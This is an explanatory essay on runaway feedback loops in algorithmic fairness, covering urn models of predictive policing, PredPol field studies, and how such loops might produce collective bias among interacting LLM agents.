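# Runaway feedback loops in algorithmic fairness and what they imply for collective bias among LLM agents

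## What is a runaway feedback loop, and when is a component "unbiased"?

A police department sends patrols to the districts where its records show the most crime. The officers record the crimes they see there, and the department uses those records to plan the next patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a system can end up sending police to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, whatever the true crime rate.

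The same arrangement occurs wherever a program's decisions determine which data it gets afterwards. A hiring program receives performance data only on the people the company hired, and a lender finds out about repayment only from people who got a loan. More recently, researchers have begun studying groups of large language models that exchange messages, so that one model's output becomes part of another's input. Some of these groups show a strong bias towards one option even though the individual models showed none when tested alone.

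### Feedback loops and gain

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The vocabulary comes from engineering. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applied it to automated decisions about people. The paper contrasted such loops with "open-loop" systems, where information runs from the person to the prediction to the decision and stops there.

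Going through 24 papers, they found five places where a decision can get back in:

- It can change who turns up next time. Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that understands them badly, so the company collects even less of their speech.
- It can change the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions.
- It can change what is on file about them, such as a credit score.
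- It can change the outcome. A lender that expects a default and therefore asks for more interest makes the default likelier.
- It can determine which cases enter the training data, which is what happens with the patrols.

A feedback loop is not harmful in itself. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender initially underestimated how interested one group of users was, and the loop removed the error because each round brought in accurate new information about those users. A loop's effect depends largely on how much of a deviation it feeds back into the next round.

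That quantity is the gain, which is the size of a small deviation after one turn of the loop divided by its size before. Suppose something pushes a system off balance by 1, and the gain is 0.5. The deviation shrinks to 0.5 after one turn, then 0.25, then 0.125. It dies out, and the deviations add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With a gain of 1.5, the same initial deviation grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and reaches about 58 after ten turns. The sum then grows without limit.

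For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, the sum 1 + *g* + *g*² + … equals 1/(1 − *g*). If the push recurs on every turn instead of happening once, the deviation settles at 1/(1 − *g*) times the size of a single push. A loop that never runs away can therefore still amplify a small, persistent bias. At a gain of 0.9, the bias becomes ten times as large.

Gain is a property of the whole loop, which is easy to forget when testing its parts. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare shows this with a microphone and a loudspeaker. The amplifier multiplies the sound by some factor, and a fraction of the speaker's output returns to the microphone. The system is stable as long as the product of that factor and that fraction stays below 1. When the lecturer walks towards the speaker, the shorter distance between microphone and speaker raises the fraction, and the room fills with a howl, even though the microphone,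 amplifier and speaker have not changed.

A loop is runaway if a small initial difference keeps growing until one option takes all or nearly all. The growth has limits, since equipment can only make a feedback howl so loud and a district's share of patrols cannot pass 100%. A gain above 1 near an even split means that the split will not last, but it does not determine where the system ends up. The gain may fall as the split becomes more lopsided, and the system may then come to rest at, say, 80 to 20.

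Many writers call feedback loops "positive" or "negative" rather than "reinforcing" or "balancing". Pagan and colleagues advise caution with "positive" and "negative", because engineers call a loop negative when it dampens deviations, while some fairness researchers call a loop negative when its results are bad. "Reinforcing" and "balancing" avoid this ambiguity.

### Unbiased by which standard?

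A component is one part of a system that someone tests on its own, such as a predictor, a ranking program, or a single agent. People use "unbiased" to mean quite different things, and whether it makes sense to expect unbiased components to form an unbiased system depends on which meaning they use.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, thought this confusion was holding back the debate. They define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that bias also depends on where a system is used, so the same program for predicting which students will succeed may be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Three standards come up often in discussions of feedback loops.

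A component can be unbiased in the sense that its estimates match the data it receives. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it is biased relative to traffic across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it, even if nothing is wrong with the learning method. Similarly, Ensign and colleagues model police who discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so the records are accurate for every place they visit.

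**Neutrality between equivalent options.** Some tasks have no true rate to match, so accuracy has no meaning in them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models choose between letters of the alphabet, any of which would have served equally well. They define bias as an initial preference for one of these equivalent options. To test for it, they asked a model to choose thousands of times, each time with no history, and checked whether its answers strayed from an even split by more than chance would explain. Such a preference is an individual bias, since a single agent shows it before any interaction.

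When most people hear that an algorithm is biased, they take it to mean that it does not **treat social groups equally**. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) cites an international standard that defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. Taken literally, this definition covers every working classifier, because a program that sorts offenders into likely and unlikely reoffenders treats them differently. People object to unwanted differences, and researchers have to choose how to measure them. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) uses the gap in accuracy between groups. On that measure, a model that is correct for 90% of men and 80% of women has a bias of 0.10.

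A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. A lending model may fit its repayment records perfectly and still turn down one group far more often. An agent that picks each of two letters equally often may rate the same CV differently when the name at the top changes. A model with no accuracy gap may be equally inaccurate for every group. So a result about letter choice is weak evidence about bias in hiring, and vice versa.

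All three tests examine the component with the loop open, so none of them measures the gain. A system made of unbiased parts can therefore still be skewed, just as sound equipment in perfect order can still howl from feedback.

### Chance or direction

Suppose a runaway loop with two options, A and B, is run ten times, and every run ends with one option taking everything. A might win five runs and B five, or A might win nine and B one.

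The five-to-five result is random lock-in. Each run ends skewed, but chance decides which option wins, so the skews cancel out on average. The nine-to-one result points to directional bias, where the same option wins most of the time and the average stays skewed. It is impossible to tell which of the two is at work from a single run, because each of the twenty runs ends skewed.

Ten runs are not many either. If both options had equal chances, a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would still occur about 2% of the time. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence that the chances are unequal.

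Random lock-in needs only a gain above 1 and some noise at the start. Directional bias needs an asymmetry somewhere, though it can be tiny. In one toy loop, the deviation towards A is multiplied by 1.5 on each turn and then nudged by 0.1 in A's favour. If chance puts B ahead by 1 at the start, the deviation runs −1, −1.4, −2.0, −2.9, and B wins. If B starts only 0.1 ahead, the deviation runs −0.1, −0.05, 0.025, 0.14, and A overtakes. When the random swings at the start are large, chance decides the winner almost regardless of the nudge, but when they are small, A wins every time. Testing only the starting position would miss the nudge, which acts only once the loop is running.

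Collective bias is the directional tendency of a group of agents to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than the others over many runs.

Random lock-in is less worrying when there are many runs. If a firm uses the same group of agents for thousands of unrelated decisions, the skews may cancel in the totals. But a city has only one police department, and residents of the district it locks onto don't benefit from the fact that it could have been another district.

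### What an LLM agent is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is an LLM with additional software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals that users often set in ordinary language, with access to tools such as a web browser or a memory. It calls these tools, together with the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". Here, an LLM agent is an LLM that acts in repeated steps and interacts with other such models.

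In the usual set-up, the model does not change between steps, and the agent's memory is a record of what has happened. The scaffolding pastes this record into the prompt (the text the model receives) each time the agent has to act. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agent designs, distinguishes this short-term memory from long-term memory, which is kept in outside storage until the agent needs it.

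An agent's memory state is the record of past interactions in its prompt. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, this record normally includes the agent's choice, its partner's choice, whether the two matched, and the points the agent earned in each of the last five rounds. With two letters to choose from, each round has four possible combinations of choices, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories in a full memory. A test of the agent's first choice covers only the empty memory state.

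This also makes a group of agents a feedback loop, even if no model is retrained. An agent's choice goes into its partner's memory and affects the partner's next choice, which then goes into the memory of whichever agent the partner meets next.

Chance also affects what an LLM writes. An LLM produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it computes a probability for every possible continuation. The software then draws one at random using those probabilities. Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely continuation, and at high temperature it picks less likely ones more often.

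The arithmetic is simple when there are two one-word answers. If the odds between them are *r* to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become *r* to the power 1/*T* at temperature *T*. Here is what happens to a model that leans 60 to 40:

| Temperature | Share of the favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

An exact tie stays a tie at every temperature, but a slight preference can look nearly neutral at one temperature and like a fixed rule at another. Any claim that an agent is neutral therefore applies to a particular temperature. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, it samples many times instead of once, and the table no longer applies exactly.

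The gain also depends on temperature. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) models a group of agents in which the gain near an even split is conformity divided by temperature, where conformity is how strongly the other agents' choices influence each agent. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise the gain above 1 without any change to the language model.

### The question

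Fairness researchers have studied feedback loops in policing, recommendation and lending for years, and have worked out when some of them run away and what stops them. Much less is known about agents. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that how biases spread and change within a group of agents is mostly unexplored. The older work would help here if it applied to agents.

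Findings about feedback loops in algorithmic fairness might carry over to groups of LLM agents, because the mathematics of gain is the same whether a crime record or a chat message is fed back. But patrol software estimates a true crime rate, and there is no equivalent true value when a group of agents chooses between two letters. The older loops also run mostly through data about the world, while the agents' loop can run entirely through their prompts. It is therefore an open question how far the fairness findings can predict what groups of LLM agents will do, and the answer may well differ between the mechanism, the size of the effect and the remedies.

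## How can accurate crime records send every patrol to one district?

A feedback loop can mislead a police department even if all its crime records are accurate. Ensign and colleagues proved this with a small model. In the model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol, which visits one district each day. The department doesn't know the districts' crime rates and learns about them only from what the patrol finds.

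### The urn model

The department's files take the form of an urn. Each red ball is a past crime record from district A, and each black ball is one from district B. A day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the patrol to the district of that colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of a visit.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
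3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in with it.

The other district gets no new ball, however much crime it had that day.

Step 2 is a generous assumption, because real officers may search harder in one district than in another, or record offenses in one place that they would ignore elsewhere. The model rules this out, so the records' only flaw is that they omit what the patrol would have found on visits it didn't make.

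Step 1 is also a favorable assumption, though less obviously, because the random draw keeps the patrol going to both districts. A department that always chose the district with more records would never visit the other one again.

Ensign and colleagues compare the outcome with a proportional standard, under which a district with 40% of the crime should get 40% of the patrols.

### Equal crime rates

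Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, so the right split of patrols is 50 to 50. The model is then a Pólya urn, which *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) traces to a 1923 paper by Eggenberger and Pólya. They meant it as a simple model of contagion, in which each infected patient a doctor sees makes another more likely.

In the long run, the share of red balls settles on a random value. If the urn starts with n_r red and n_b black balls, that value follows the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), whose density at *x* is proportional to *x*^(n_r − 1) · (1 − *x*)^(n_b − 1). With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

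The crime rate doesn't appear in the formula. The urn doesn't change on days when the officer finds nothing, so a lower crime rate slows the process without changing where it ends.

A longer history makes the outcome less random but no more correct. With 6 red and 4 black balls at the start, the final share of red averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. If the department collected those 1,000 records during a decade of heavier patrols in district A, accurate new records will never correct the imbalance, however many it adds.

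This is not yet a runaway loop. An early deviation neither grows nor dies out on average, so the gain is 1.

### A difference of one percentage point

Now let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. A's fair share of the patrols is 10/21, or about 47.6%.

Call A's current share of the balls *x*, and the total number of balls *T*. The patrol goes to A with probability *x* and finds a crime there with probability 0.10, and the new red ball raises A's share by about (1 − *x*)/*T*. It goes to B with probability 1 − *x* and finds a crime with probability 0.11, and the new black ball lowers A's share by about *x*/*T*. The expected change in one day is therefore about

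[0.10·*x*(1 − *x*) − 0.11·(1 − *x*)*x*] / *T* = −0.01·*x*(1 − *x*) / *T*.

This drift is negative for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the share falls even at 47.6%, where it ought to stay. The drift is zero only at 0 and 1, and a share just below 1 moves further away from 1, so a share that starts between 0 and 1 can only settle at 0.

Renlund's analysis explains why luck doesn't overcome such a weak drift. Each day's step shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of days so far. Steps of that size add up to infinity, so a steady drift can carry the share any distance. Their squares add up to a finite number, so the random errors eventually stop accumulating. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) states that when an urn gains a random number of balls at each draw, as this one does, the colour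 with the higher average gain takes over the whole urn with probability 1. District B therefore ends up with every patrol, even if A started with most of the records.

This is a directional bias, since every run ends with all patrols in B. The direction is correct, because B does have more crime, but the loop exaggerates a difference of one percentage point.

Whether sending every patrol to B counts as a failure depends on what the department wants. May and Flournoy study this urn because it suits clinical trials, where the balls stand for two treatments and a good response adds a ball. In a trial, the urn is meant to send nearly every patient to the better treatment. A police department that cared only about how many crimes its one patrol found would likewise want the patrol in B every day. The objection to the urn is that A has almost as much crime but ends up with no police, while residents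 of B get all the surveillance.

### How long the runaway takes

One district receives every patrol only in the limit, and the approach to that limit can be very slow. The calculation below is not from Ensign and colleagues, but it follows from May and Flournoy's theorem on the speed of convergence. As the number of patrols *N* grows, the losing district's share falls in proportion to *N* raised to the power (lower rate ÷ higher rate) − 1. For rates of 10% and 11%, the exponent is 10/11 − 1 = −1/11, so halving A's share takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many patrols.

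If each district starts with ten records and chance plays no part, A's share falls from a half to a third after about 290,000 patrols, or 790 years at one a day, and to 10% after about three trillion. On any realistic timescale, chance matters far more. If the two rates were equal, chance alone would spread the final shares from the same start with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A real city with rates this close would look much like the equal-rates case, with shares staying near wherever history and early chance had put them.

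A's share falls much faster when the rates differ more. With a rate of 10% in A and 20% in the other district, A's share halves with only four times as many patrols. If each district starts with ten records, A's share falls to a third after about 250 patrols and to 10% after about 4,800.

B's share grows slowly because the old records far outnumber each new one. When A holds nearly all the balls, B's small share grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.01/*T* per patrol, where *T* is the number of balls in the urn. With 1,000 balls, the factor is about 1.00001, and it gets closer to 1 as more balls are added.

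Old records slow the shift of patrols toward one district, so discarding them speeds it up. If a department plans each month's patrols using only the previous month's finds, and makes enough patrols for luck to average out, the odds in favour of B grow by a factor of 1.1 every month. They go from even to 99 to 1 in about 48 months. Discarding old records also changes the equal-rates case. Sooner or later, by chance, a month passes without a find in one of the districts. That district then has no records and gets no more visits, so the random lock-in is complete.

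So the common-sense remedy for a biased history, discarding old data, can make this loop run away faster.

### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn about crime when residents call it in. Ensign and colleagues call these reported incidents, and distinguish them from discovered incidents, which officers witness and record themselves. Reports come from both districts every day, wherever the patrol is. In the model, patrols don't affect how often people report crime. In the calculation here, reports also follow the true crime rates, which is another generous assumption.

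Let the crime rates be *a* in district A and *b* in district B. Each report adds a weight *w* to the urn, and each discovery adds 1 − *w*. A visit to A then adds, on average, *a* of red and *wb* of black. A visit to B adds *wa* of red and *b* of black. Renlund's general formula turns these four numbers into the drift of A's share:

*f*(*x*) = *Dx*² − [*D* + *w*(*a* + *b*)]*x* + *wa*, where *D* = (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*).

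If the reports have any weight, the drift is positive (*wa*) at *x* = 0 and negative (−*wb*) at *x* = 1. The share therefore moves away from both extremes and settles at a single point between them, so neither district ends up with every patrol.

The resting point still differs from the true share. Putting *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) into the formula makes the report terms cancel and leaves −*Dx*(1 − *x*), which is zero only if the two rates are equal or discoveries have no weight. This is why reported incidents, in Ensign and colleagues' words, "can attenuate the degree of runaway feedback" but not remove it.

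They approximate the resting point, but the quadratic has an exact solution:

*x* = { *D* + *w*(*a* + *b*) − √( [*D* + *w*(*a* + *b*)]² − 4*Dwa* ) } / (2*D*).

In this form the minus sign gives the stable root whichever district has more crime. (If *D* is zero, the equation is linear and gives the true share.) For rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, *D* is 0.005, *w*(*a* + *b*) is 0.105 and *wa* is 0.05. The share is then (0.11 − √0.0111)/0.01, or about 46.4%, against a true 47.6%. Other weights give these results:

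| Weight on each report | District A's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 25% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |

Even a small weight on reports produces most of their effect. One reason is that reports arrive from two districts a day and discoveries from only one, so at equal weights reports supply about two thirds of what goes into the urn. Reports also bring the urn to its resting point sooner. At equal weights, and leaving chance aside, an early error halves each time the number of patrols roughly triples, rather than each time it grows 2,048-fold.

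The remaining error grows with the difference between the districts. With equal weights and rates of 10% and 20%, district A gets 26.8% of the patrols, although its true share is 33.3%. The shortfall is now more than six percentage points, up from about one.

### PredPol and the Oakland simulations

An urn is not a commercial product, so there is a question of whether actual software behaves this way. PredPol, a program that several police departments have used, relies on a model borrowed from seismology. Its developers describe trials of the method in Los Angeles and Kent in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). The name of the model is Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence, and the idea is that a crime raises the risk of further crimes nearby for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The predicted rate in a district at time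 *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where the sum runs over all earlier incidents in the district and *tᵢ* is the time of each one. The district's background rate is μ. Each incident raises the prediction at once by θω, and the rise then fades at a speed set by ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, half of it is gone after a week.

θ is one incident's effect summed over all future time, or the number of further crimes the model expects it to set off. This gain is meant to describe crime causing more crime. The formula has no term for patrols, so a burst of records that followed extra patrols can look like aftershocks.

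The formula uses only the times and places of incidents, not residents' race or income. It resembles the urn in that respect, but unlike the urn, it gives incidents less weight as they age.

Ensign and colleagues tested both the urn and PredPol's algorithm on data from Oakland. They took the "true" crime rates from a study by Lum and Isaac that estimated drug offences independently of police records. The three districts they used started with 609, 379 and 7 recorded incidents. The first district had 56.7% of the estimated crime when paired with the second, and 61.0% when paired with the third.

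The starting records are already inaccurate. In the first pair, the first district has 61.6% of the recorded incidents, which is a modest error. In the other pair, it has 98.9%, leaving the second district with about 1% of the records despite having 39% of the crime.

When the urn learned only from discovered incidents, it put too many patrols in the first district instead of matching the true shares. Adding reported incidents reduced the error but didn't remove it. By the same calculation as before, halving the losing district's share would take about 19 times as many patrols in the first pair and about 7 times as many in the other, so the drift is much faster than with 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's algorithm in place of the urn and found the same kind of runaway feedback.

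These simulations generate crimes at random, using the estimated rates. They show that the problem isn't limited to the urn model, but they can't show how large it was in Oakland itself.

The loop can also arise without an aftershock formula. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing, an older practice that uses simple statistics to find the areas with the most recorded crime. Both developed bias through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. The weight that predictive models give to recent incidents may be part of the reason, given the effect of forgetting in the urn model.

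### Repairing the records

The urn model fails because it counts discovered incidents without adjusting for how often the patrol visited each district. If A and B have similar crime rates but the patrol visits A nine times as often, A will produce roughly nine times as many records. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discounting each discovered incident more heavily the more likely the patrol was to be there.

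In the two-district urn, the department now adds a crime found in A to its files only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a crime found in B only with a probability equal to A's. With A's share again called *x*, the expected number of new red balls per day is now *x* · *a* · (1 − *x*), and the expected number of new black balls is (1 − *x*) · *b* · *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the expected numbers are in the ratio *a* to *b* whatever the current split. For rates of 10% and 11%, A's share approaches 47.6% from any starting point where both colours are present.

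Survey statisticians have long used the same idea in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability of having made it. Suppose A gets 90% of 1,000 patrols and B gets the rest. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, officers find about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Dividing by the patrol probabilities gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 11/0.1 = 110, which matches the ratio of the crime rates. Randomly discarding finds makes the same correction on average. If *x* is A's share of patrols, keeping a find from A with probability 1 − *x* is equivalent, on average, to weighting it by 1/*x* and then multiplying by *x*(1 − *x*). That second factor is the same for both districts, so it doesn't change the ratio between them.

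A department can apply the repair by filtering incidents before they enter the software. It doesn't need access to the software's internals, which matters because PredPol was a commercial system. In Ensign and colleagues' experiments, this filtering stopped the runaway feedback and let the systems learn the true crime rates.

The repair is slow when the existing records are badly skewed, because it corrects only new ones. In the Oakland pair that starts at 98.9%, the filter would at first discard about 98% of the crimes that police find. If visits to the two districts turned up crimes 61% and 39% of the time, it would take roughly 7,700 patrols to bring the first district's share down to 80%. Weighting the records instead of discarding them wastes less data, but a single crime found in a district that police rarely visit can change the estimate a lot.

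The filter also has to leave reported incidents alone. Residents' calls don't depend on where the patrol was, so discounting them creates an error in the opposite direction. If a department used only reports and filtered them anyway, the odds would settle at the square root of the true odds, and Oakland's 61.0% would become 55.6%.

Every district must have some chance of a visit, and the department must know what that chance was. Patrolling only the top-ranked districts leaves the others with no observations, which no weight can make up for, so some patrols have to go to lower-ranked districts.

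Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, worked out how well a department could do if it chose its patrols with this in mind. In this version there are *k* officers and *d* districts, and each officer can catch one crime a day. The department wants to minimise the crimes it misses but never sees them, so the proof counts idle officers instead. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers. It misses five crimes. Three misses were unavoidable with four officers and seven crimes, and the other two match the two idle officers in the second district. Reducing the number of idle officers, which the department can count, therefore reduces avoidable misses by the same amount.

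The paper uses this to show that an algorithm exists whose total excess loss over the best fixed deployment grows no faster than *kd*√(*Tk*) over *T* days, so the average daily excess shrinks towards zero. If residents reported every crime, the bound would be *kd*√(*T* log *k*), which is smaller but grows at the same rate over time. A department that sees only the crime it discovers can therefore still perform near the best fixed deployment on average, and the urn fails because of how it uses its records. The paper left open the best bound for a department that has discoveries and only some of the reports, as most departments do.

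Both the repair and this algorithm assume that patrols observe crime without changing it. If patrols deter crime, or push it into the next district, the rate the department is trying to learn changes whenever the patrols move. The repair also keeps the assumption that officers find crime at its true rate. It corrects for how often police visit a place, but not for what they do there. If officers in A recorded only half the crimes they would have recorded in B, the repaired urn would settle at a ratio of 5 to 11 and give A 31% of the patrols instead of 47.6%.

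## Has predictive policing run away in practice?

Much of the debate began with a simulation. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) set out to compare Oakland's police records of drug crime with actual drug crime, which nobody records in full. To estimate it, they built a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census. According to an explainer from the American Mathematical Society, this population included data on gender, age, race, household income and home location. They then used a national survey on drug use to estimate the probability that someone with a given profile had used illegal drugs.

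Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and varied mainly with population density. Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square on the map. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was roughly equal in both groups according to the survey.

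This large skew was already in the records, and the algorithm passed it on. No feedback loop produced it. Nobody patrolled the flagged squares, so the forecasts could not affect the next day's records.

In a further run, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm estimated with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had flagged.

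The 20% increase is assumed rather than measured. It also limits growth, because it applies to each day's real records. A square the algorithm flags every day ends up with only 1.2 times its real records. The simulation therefore shows a loop that amplifies an existing difference but doesn't run away.

Although a common objection is that PredPol was never meant for drug arrests, the Oakland data also covered drug incidents that led to no arrest, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The company advised departments against predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. But the news outlet The Markup (2021) examined PredPol's forecasts and found departments predicting it anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences.

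### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm with working officers in Los Angeles, in trials described in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, produced the map, and the officers didn't know which. The trials lasted between 167 and 239 days per division, from November 2011 to January 2013.

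With an average amount of patrol time, burglary and vehicle crime fell by 7.4% on days when the algorithm guided patrols and by 3.5% on days when analysts did, though the second fall was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as an improvement over the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues concede that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Several of the researchers who ran the trial also had a financial stake in PredPol, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out. If the fall is real, it could weaken the feedback loop, because patrols that prevent crime also reduce the crime records that would send them back.

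Brantingham and colleagues went on to ask whether the algorithm changed who got arrested. Across the three divisions, the racial breakdown of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day. Inside the boxes, the number of arrests rose sharply:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per crime, analyst days | Arrests per crime, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
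| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Their explanation is that the algorithm chose boxes with more crime, so officers had more crimes to make arrests for. Arrests per recorded crime stayed level or fell. Dividing by recorded crime works only if patrols don't affect how many crimes are recorded, and the feedback argument is that they do. The assumption is reasonable for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. But the count included crimes of every type, some of which police may have recorded only because officers were present.

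The racial breakdown of arrests inside the boxes didn't change significantly either, but the numbers are small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the boxes on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the arrest counts, runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so the trial can't rule out a substantial shift.

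A few months may also be too short to reveal a slow loop, and the urn model gives little reason to expect a fast one. But a longer trial with the same design would not have detected a slow loop either. The trial randomly assigned each day to the algorithm or the analyst, and records from both kinds of day went into the same police data. If patrols on an algorithm day produced extra records, both the algorithm and the analyst could use them the next morning. Any skew that built up over time would affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. To detect it, researchers would have to assign whole divisions or cities to one method for years.

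The comparison was also with analysts who chose hot spots themselves, and Semsar and colleagues found feedback in simulated hot-spot policing too. Even if the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, both could have been drifting.

### The leaked predictions

Gizmodo found PredPol's actual forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021.

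In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. But in the median jurisdiction, the correlation between a neighbourhood's number of predictions and its Black population was only 0.16, and ten places didn't follow the general trend. In some of those, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks or main roads in affluent areas.

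This is good evidence that the software's forecasts were skewed in real departments, but much weaker evidence of a feedback loop. The Markup added up each neighbourhood's predictions over the whole period, and a constant skew can produce the same total as a growing one. It also had no independent measure of crime, so it couldn't tell how much of the targeting reflected real differences between neighbourhoods.

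The biggest gap is in the data on patrols. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests, and nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded to the predictions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2% of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. If officers really did ignore the rest, the predictions could hardly have influenced the next round of crime data, and the feedback loop's gain would be close to zero, however skewed the software's output was. Among the departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests.

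### How patrols changed the records

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the field study that comes closest to measuring the loop. It covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol picked 24 boxes per district for each shift. In November 2019, the department added home and commercial burglary to the crimes behind its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept computing the old set, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes that the same formula picked but officers never saw.

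Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from a typical level of about 9. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000, from a typical level of about 0.5. Traffic incidents rose too, but that estimate is only marginally significant. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people without a comparable fall among Black people, and Black people made up a disproportionate share of the extra arrests in traffic incidents.

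Whether patrols created a feedback loop depended on which of these records went back into the software. Gunshot calls did, so a patrol that led to more of them made another patrol there more likely. Serious crimes mostly did too, but patrols made them rarer, so the software became less likely to select the same box again. Traffic incidents were not an input, so their increase did not affect later predictions. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime a department feeds in.

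The fall in serious crime is about five times the rise in gunshot calls. Taken at face value, this suggests a balancing loop in this city, the opposite of a runaway. But the estimates are too imprecise to be sure, and the fall in serious crime is barely statistically significant. Jabri also had no data on where patrols went, and inferred their presence from the boxes.

A balancing loop can oscillate if the data arrive late. In the simulations of *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026), crime stayed steady when police had prompt data. With delayed data, police responded to patterns that had already changed, and crime rose and fell in cycles.

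### When residents report unequally

PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that some areas received more boxes because people there reported more crime. This defence has some force, because a system that uses only victims' reports avoids the feedback loop created by incidents that police discover themselves. But the defence assumes that people everywhere are equally likely to report a crime.

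Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when victims in some districts report crime less often than in others. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, in which the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% by district. From these rates they simulated six years of crime, trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or on the records, so there was no feedback loop.

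The model still put hot spots in the wrong places. In Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, it predicted only 20.4% of the actual number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it predicted 126.1%. A simple moving average gave similar results, so the problem wasn't specific to PredPol's type of model.

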